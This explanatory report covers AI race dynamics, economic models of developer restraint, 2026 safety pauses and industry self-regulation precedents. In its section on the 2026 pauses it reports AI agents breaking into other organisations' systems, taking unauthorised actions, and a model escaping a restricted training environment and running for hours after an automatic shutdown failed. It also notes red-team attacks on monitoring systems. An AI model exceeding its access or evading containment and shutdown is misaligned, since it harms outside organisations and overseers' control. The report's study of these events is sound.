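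Making developers spend more on safety reduces risk much less without a common rule, because they respond by racing harder. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left. Risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. Developers also race harder when safety research becomes more productive, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the improvement in the cases Gan tried.

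Gan assesses the White House Accord on this basis. The Accord's controls and audits do not limit speed, so developers in the model still face the 8.3% hurdle and race as fast as before. Audits could lower risk, by up to roughly the amounts above, if they led companies to do more or better safety work. Writing the same controls into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose its speed. Gan's model does not cover how well the audits would work, so it cannot show whether they would catch a dangerous AI model before release.

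### How much depends on the 75%

The 75% risk is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where it is a judgement about unrestrained development. Gan treats it as the top of a range and repeats the calculation at 25%. At that level, racing developers accept a month's delay if it avoids at least 1.7% of hazard, compared with 8.3% when the risk is 75%. These thresholds are about 7 and 33 times the common rule's, respectively. The common rule lowers risk from 25% to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 points when the starting risk is 75%.

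The finding about one developer's restraint is more robust than the 75% figure. Gan does not report the 25% case for a single restrained developer, but if its rivals did not react, the formula gives a risk of about 18%, which achieves 31% of the common rule's gain. One of three developers controls about a third of the hazard at either level of risk. The result is more sensitive to the number of developers and to the assumption that their hazards add up.

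No value of κ fits the model if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, because impatience and the shared hazard would then make developers race faster than Gan assumes, even without a contest for the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. The model also fails to fit if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

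Another restriction, which matters more for voluntary restraint, is that developers in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so none can slow down for a few months, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

### When the danger itself holds developers back

AI executives have said they would like to slow down if others did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as evidence that each firm prefers to slow down only if its rivals do.

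In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when such firms could manage without an agreement. In their model, two developers choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than the maximum. There is no danger while both developers stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard either stays level or grows as the leader moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

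Each developer's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose both are at the safety threshold and, for simplicity, that the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival does not keep up. These two gains divide the possibilities into three regions. The figures below use α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

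| Hazard above the threshold | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Both earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Each prefers that both hold back, but will race against a rival that always races |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Racing ahead is not worth the risk, even if the rival never responds |

(When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

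In the high-hazard region, a developer that races past the threshold exposes both itself and its rival to the full danger. It would gain a lead but probably not survive long enough to benefit from it. The prospect of losing its own profits is therefore enough to deter it, even without threats, an agreement, or concern for the public.

The middle region is an assurance game played over time. Fudenberg and Koh show that both developers can keep to a safe pace if each would race permanently once the other broke away, but racing can also persist. In one of their examples, the leader is at the safety threshold and slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both are safe from then on. Otherwise, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

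In the model, restraint is more likely when safety research advances faster, the hazard is higher, and developers care more about the future. But if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader may prefer to keep racing, even at a level of hazard that would have held it back when the gap was smaller.

Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate which region the AI industry is in. They also assume that both developers know the hazard and agree on it. Real executives disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a developer that believed the hazard was low would race while a more worried rival held back. The model has only two developers, so each has one rival to watch. Five developers could in principle deter one another in the same way, but a single developer that believed the hazard was low would be enough to push the frontier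 past the threshold.

### What rivals cannot see

Restraint based on mutual observation is weaker when developers can hide their progress. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a developer's new capabilities become visible to its rival. A developer can race unnoticed during this lag. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first developer has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both are now moving at maximum speed.

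In the middle region, restraint lasts only if the lag in detecting cheating is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing developer needs to add one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6 the limit is only about 0.09, because developers who are less afraid of disaster need to be able to detect cheating sooner. In the high-hazard region the lag does not matter, because racing ahead does not benefit a developer even when nobody notices.

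Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. By the same reasoning, a pause that applies only to releases, such as Anthropic's, has a weakness. If the company keeps training models it does not release, the lag gets longer and rivals have less reason to trust that it has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates this problem, since it assumes that a hidden AI model creates no risk until the company deploys it.

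In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is typically long enough, a developer that stopped would fall behind before its rival knew to follow, so both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Each developer may also suspect that the other would never stop. When that suspicion is strong, both always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. When it is weak, two sensible developers are very unlikely to race forever.

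In that model, better monitoring can make each developer prefer to stop second, because a developer that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible, and only a larger one makes it possible again.

Governments face a similar problem. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that restraint between two countries lasts only while each would still have time to respond if the other secretly advanced.

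### Why the models disagree

Voluntary restraint fails in Gan's model partly because developers cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge or reward one that keeps it. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, which makes restraint possible in the middle region.

But this cannot explain the high-hazard region, where restraint lasts even without punishment. There, the results differ because the models calculate danger differently. Gan adds up each developer's contribution, so a lone racer creates only a third of the hazard that three would. It can also win nearly the whole prize, so it gains by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh treat danger as a weakest-link problem in which only the most advanced developer matters, so the first to break away creates all of it.

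This difference also affects how much each developer's restraint can reduce the hazard. In Gan's model, any of the three developers can remove about a third of the hazard by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a developer that is behind removes none of it by slowing down, but the leader can remove all of it for as long as it stays ahead. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay while it has a significant lead therefore makes more sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Gan's.

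Which picture fits better depends on the danger. If AI becomes uncontrollable once anyone passes a certain level of capability, the leader's position matters most. If each company could lose control of its own models through its own mistakes, each one adds to the total risk. Both are plausible, and a developer deciding whether to slow down alone can't be sure which it faces. The optimistic result also depends on more conditions. There must be two developers rather than five or more, they must agree about the hazard, and, unless the hazard is very high, each must have a clear view of what the other is doing.

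### How people behave in a race game

There is little direct evidence on whether competitors in such a race respond to each other as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested it with people they recruited online. They analysed 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The units each player earned in a round also favoured speed:

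| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the proportion of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

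Raising the maximum risk made little difference to how often participants chose unsafe. From the second round on, they did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a typical nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe could expect about 27 each, or about 7 if the maximum risk was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but found neither effect.

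Fernández Domingos and Han then looked at how choices related to the previous round, which they had not originally planned to do. For a participant who had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of choosing unsafe next. This looks like Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each developer matches what the other does. But when they allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction may be pairs settling into a habit.

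The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first move. After a participant's own unsafe move, being ahead no longer made the next choice safer.

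The game also left out the risk of a shared disaster, on which both models depend. An unsafe player could beat its rivals but endangered only its own winnings, and a player who lost the race faced no risk. The experiment offers some support for the idea that unsafe choices spread between rivals, but it did not test whether fear of a shared disaster would stop them.

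## What have AI developers' separate commitments achieved?

Economic models differ on whether one developer's caution makes its rivals more careful. AI companies have written their own safety policies since 2023, and two of them stopped some of their work in 2026, so there is now a record to compare with these models.

### The case for acting separately

A company can adopt a safety policy once its own board approves, without waiting for other companies as it would in a joint arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's law requiring such documents had not yet taken effect.

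Companies that act separately can also try different safeguards and correct their mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In 2026 it stopped listing exact safeguards for future models because it had found such lists too rigid. If a common rule had copied Anthropic's first policy in 2023, every developer would have been bound by the same faults until all of them agreed on a change.

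Lawmakers can borrow whatever works from developers' separate commitments. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" makes the most ambitious argument, that a careful leader prompts its rivals to be more careful too. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that a company has the most influence on its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

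In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi treats that concession as the main weakness of the argument. A company that stays ahead to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race on capability, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The blogger adds that the company does not have to lead, since Amodei thinks it can improve others' safety practices from second place.

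### How a safety framework works

A company with a safety framework names a dangerous level of ability (a threshold), tests whether a model has reached it, and applies matching safeguards if it has. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

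In August 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might meet the higher threshold, Critical, for cyberattacks, and OpenAI could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then required its strictest security for work with Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

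So a threshold that a company sets for itself can impose real delay. OpenAI also acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof. This matters because tests can easily understate what a model can do, for instance if the testers do not give it good instructions or the right tools.

### Similar headings, different rules

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published policies:

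| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
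| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | – |

Only the policies of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine. Of the five companies at or close to the frontier, xAI is the only one whose policy does not have all nine. However, METR used the version of Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite, which changed the conditions for halting.

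Policies with the same headings can contain different rules. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The first two baselines stay fixed as AI improves. Meta's wording may mean a comparison with everything else an attacker could use. If so, a rival's careless release could put a Meta model back under the threshold without any change in the model or the policy.

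The policies also cover different dangers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, the danger most closely tied to the pace of the field. METR lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. Even if all four companies followed their policies, a model that dramatically sped up AI research could therefore trigger new safeguards at the other three but not at Meta.

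### Did the companies do what they promised?

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, they promised to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

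This method measures disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. The low scores show that outsiders could not confirm that the companies had kept this promise, but the companies may still have kept it.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Four companies later joined the original sixteen, and ten months after the deadline twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining six as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute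 and Zhipu.

All the American companies at or near the frontier kept this promise, but none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) did. Publishing a document was the easiest of the commitments. The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but by METR's count only eight of the twenty had published any conditions for halting development.

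### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' policies take their competitors' actions into account. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

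The clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing help that a rival's model already gives prevents little harm. It makes much less sense for accidents or loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models safer. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could also lead all of them to loosen their policies.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. In the current text, it instead makes recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

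Semafor described the old rule as a binary trigger and quoted a board member who preferred a more flexible response over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people tie themselves to the mast so that they can't change their minds when tempted. A company that can weigh its competitive position when danger arises has made a much weaker promise, even if it ends up making the same decision.

The new policy keeps some firm commitments. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what rivals do. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and it could adopt that safeguard at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's, it will make a serious effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything. This makes a limited form of the Race to the Top a written rule. An April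 2026 revision added that Anthropic might pause even when none of its conditions about competitors applied.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work that summer and again in the autumn.

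In the *pre-training* stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the later *reinforcement learning* stage, it practises tasks by trial and error and receives rewards for success.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet in research systems; reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Its agents broke into other companies; Astra might be Critical |
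| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, most of which had resumed by 1 September | Its agents took unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had validated its fixes and done more testing | A model escaped a restricted training environment |
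| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei |

None of these pauses was a complete stop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a summer pause limited to tests and to training that Anthropic considered high-risk. OpenAI's September pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company would abandon the run that produced the escaped model and start a new one.

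The companies have described the costs of their commitments but have not given a total. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. Anews reported that in November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

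According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects along with its November delay. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month gap, and between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over Chinese models, which he puts at six to twelve months in general.

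An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. The post also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the November delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when its safeguards are ready. But the post mentions evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in the October filing for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

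A short pause can also benefit a company if its staff and investors reward caution. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning its delay became news, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

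Anthropic also announced that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The rule addresses the pace of research more directly than delaying a release does, but outsiders would find it very hard to check.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

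### Did any rival slow down?

There is no clear case of one company pausing because another had. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Meta's acceleration. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some releases but that neither was stopping.

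Anthropic was probably holding back some of its own training when it said this. It disclosed on 1 September that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents in July, so the two companies' pauses probably overlapped. But OpenAI had no public sign of Anthropic's pause, and a developer can't respond to what it can't see, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Each of the first three pauses followed misbehaviour by the company's own models, so common causes explain their timing better than imitation does. The cause of Anthropic's November delay is less clear. No incident prompted it, and it came after OpenAI's September pause and months of public pressure, so OpenAI's example may have contributed.

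Examples of developers copying each other are easier to find among measures that barely slow them down. In September Amodei said that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month the White House Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. The two companies also built similar automatic monitors and brought in METR to review their incidents, though they may have done so independently because they faced similar problems.

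This is good evidence for a modest version of the Race to the Top. A company can match a rival by giving evaluators access or adopting a monitoring tool without falling far behind, but if it matches a rival's pause, it gives up some of the advantage the pause gave it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

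### From promises to legal duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its own published policy can therefore be breaking the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies that spend billions on training, but a court case would also damage a company's reputation.

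Rost uses a definition of accountability with three requirements. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Voluntary frameworks help meet the first requirement, and a law, SB 53, begins to meet the other two. American regulation of medical devices goes much further. Rost rates its accountability as strong because the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation.

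Under SB 53, each developer still sets its own thresholds, and a company may promise less once breaking a promise becomes unlawful. Anthropic already uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its own policy, so the promises California enforces may not be the company's most demanding.

Europe's approach gives a regulator more say. The AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them one way to show that they comply. Signatories must define their own measurable levels of risk, based partly on a model's capabilities and including at least one level that the model has not reached, but they have to answer to the European Commission's AI Office.

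Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the omission matters little for catastrophic risks because the other chapters deal with transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it, so it has the same underlying duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Unlike the Act, the Seoul commitments carried no formal consequence for a company that published nothing.

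### More testing, but no measure of total risk

Outside testing has clearly increased. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's published assessments of the risks from sabotage and automated research. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This gave Anthropic a chance to fix them before an AI model or an intruder could exploit them.

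But the incidents of 2026 happened at companies with some of the most complete frameworks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both contained all nine elements in METR's comparison, yet their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This was partly because the failures came during testing and training, before release. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, which it is now rewriting.

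OpenAI's September incident was an early test of the safeguards it had added in August. The company had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. When a model got around the restrictions on its internet access, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

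Separate commitments may have reduced risk despite these incidents, since there might have been more or worse incidents without the frameworks. A company that monitors its models more closely will also find more misbehaviour, so a careful developer can look worse than a careless one. The models also became more capable, which could raise total risk even if every safeguard improved. Separating these effects would require comparable figures from several developers, such as the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent activity under the same monitoring standard. Each developer currently decides largely for itself what to monitor and how to count incidents.

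## What have other industries gained from joint rules?

Companies in other industries, like AI developers, could each improve only their own conduct, and outsiders could not easily tell which companies were careful. US nuclear operators, US chemical makers and Western clothing brands all adopted common rules after disasters. The nuclear and clothing schemes had inspectors and real penalties, and safety improved under both. The chemical scheme began with neither, and its members cut pollution no faster than companies that stayed out.

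| | US nuclear power | US chemicals | Bangladeshi garments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Responsible Care, 1989 | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 |
| What prompted it | The Three Mile Island accident | The Bhopal disaster and falling public trust | The Rana Plaza collapse |
| Who joined | Every operator | Members of the main trade association, about a tenth of firms | Brands that chose to sign, with trade unions |
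| Who inspected | Teams that included other operators' staff | Nobody at first; companies assessed themselves | Independent inspectors |
| What happened after a failure | Pressure from other executives, with insurance and the operating licence at stake | Offers of help | Factories lost the brands' orders; unions could take brands to arbitration |
| What changed | Emergency shutdowns fell from six a year to none at most plants | Members improved no faster than non-members | Factories fixed over 80% of the faults |

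### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Only one company ran the plant, but the public and the government turned against the whole industry, as Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Japan reacted even more strongly to the Fukushima accident of 2011, and nearly all its reactors stayed shut for several years. An operator could therefore run its own plants perfectly and still lose its business through another operator's mistake. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of the period, takes its title from this idea.

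The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Every company that runs or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators and other specialists from rival companies, visits each plant. The team judges the plant by standards that the industry helped to write and that often go beyond the law. INPO then gives the company's chief executive a private grade, from 1 for excellent to 5 for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced. In 2006 companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, who took home what they learned at other plants.

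An operator that ignores a bad grade comes under growing pressure. INPO's chief executive speaks to the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership, which it had never done as of 2007. Suspension would make it hard to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, covers only INPO members. The insurer also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

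The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to revoke an operator's licence. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown, as King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO forced out a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

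In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and accident rates among staff had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) counts only two events at commercial reactors between 2007 and 2023 serious enough to meet the agency's criteria for an "abnormal occurrence".

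INPO cannot take all the credit. The accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. Operators had a commercial reason to improve too, since a reactor sells no electricity while it is shut down. Serious lapses also continued. In 1987 the NRC fined dozens of operators at the Peach Bottom plant for sleeping on duty. In 2002 INPO warned every plant about severe damage to a reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which it blamed partly on a poor safety culture.

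### Chemicals and the shelter of a common label

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the whole industry's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

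Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

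King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

US law requires plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighting each by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with similar ones:

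relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, in that sector and year.

A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than its peers. (King and Lenox also standardised the scores, and averaged them across each firm's plants.)

Firms with high emissions for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that stricter test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither test showed any sign that membership helped. The study covers only emissions, so members may have made more progress on other parts of the codes, such as preparing for emergencies.

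Poor performers have reasons to join such a scheme. If every company responded to public pressure in its own way, outsiders could use the differences to identify the worst ones. A common label hides these differences behind what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". It also works as informal insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. Poor performers gain most from this protection, and once they have joined, they are under less pressure to improve. Campaigners may turn their attention to companies without the label, which could help explain why non-members improved faster.

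The association was also trying to protect the industry's reputation. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch but don't do it run out of fish, whereas a trade association can improve its industry's image even if its members go on polluting.

The association later changed course. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

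### Garment factories after Rana Plaza

Western clothing brands buy from factories in Bangladesh that they do not own. Before 2013, brands generally wrote their own codes of conduct for suppliers and paid auditors to check that suppliers followed them. These codes did not prevent frequent disasters. Between 2006 and 2009, 213 fires in the country's garment factories killed 414 workers, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

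H&M, Primark and other European brands then signed the Bangladesh Accord, an agreement with trade unions on fire and building safety. A group of North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both inspected factories and oversaw repairs, as NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* describes. A factory that refused to comply lost the business of every brand in the scheme. This gave the joint rules much more force than one brand's code, because a factory dropped by a single brand can look for another buyer, but may have few left if dozens drop it together.

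The schemes differed in who could hold the brands to their promises. The companies ran the Alliance, whereas the Accord was a legally binding contract that unions could enforce through arbitration. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases in The Hague accusing two brands of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

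The Accord also published its findings. *Bangladesh blowback* (Brown, 2014) describes inspection reports with photographs of the hazards and deadlines for fixing them. Within a few months of the first regular inspections, a dozen factories had to evacuate temporarily because their buildings were an immediate danger. The first round covered 1,106 factories and found 80,000 safety problems, or about 72 per factory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*.

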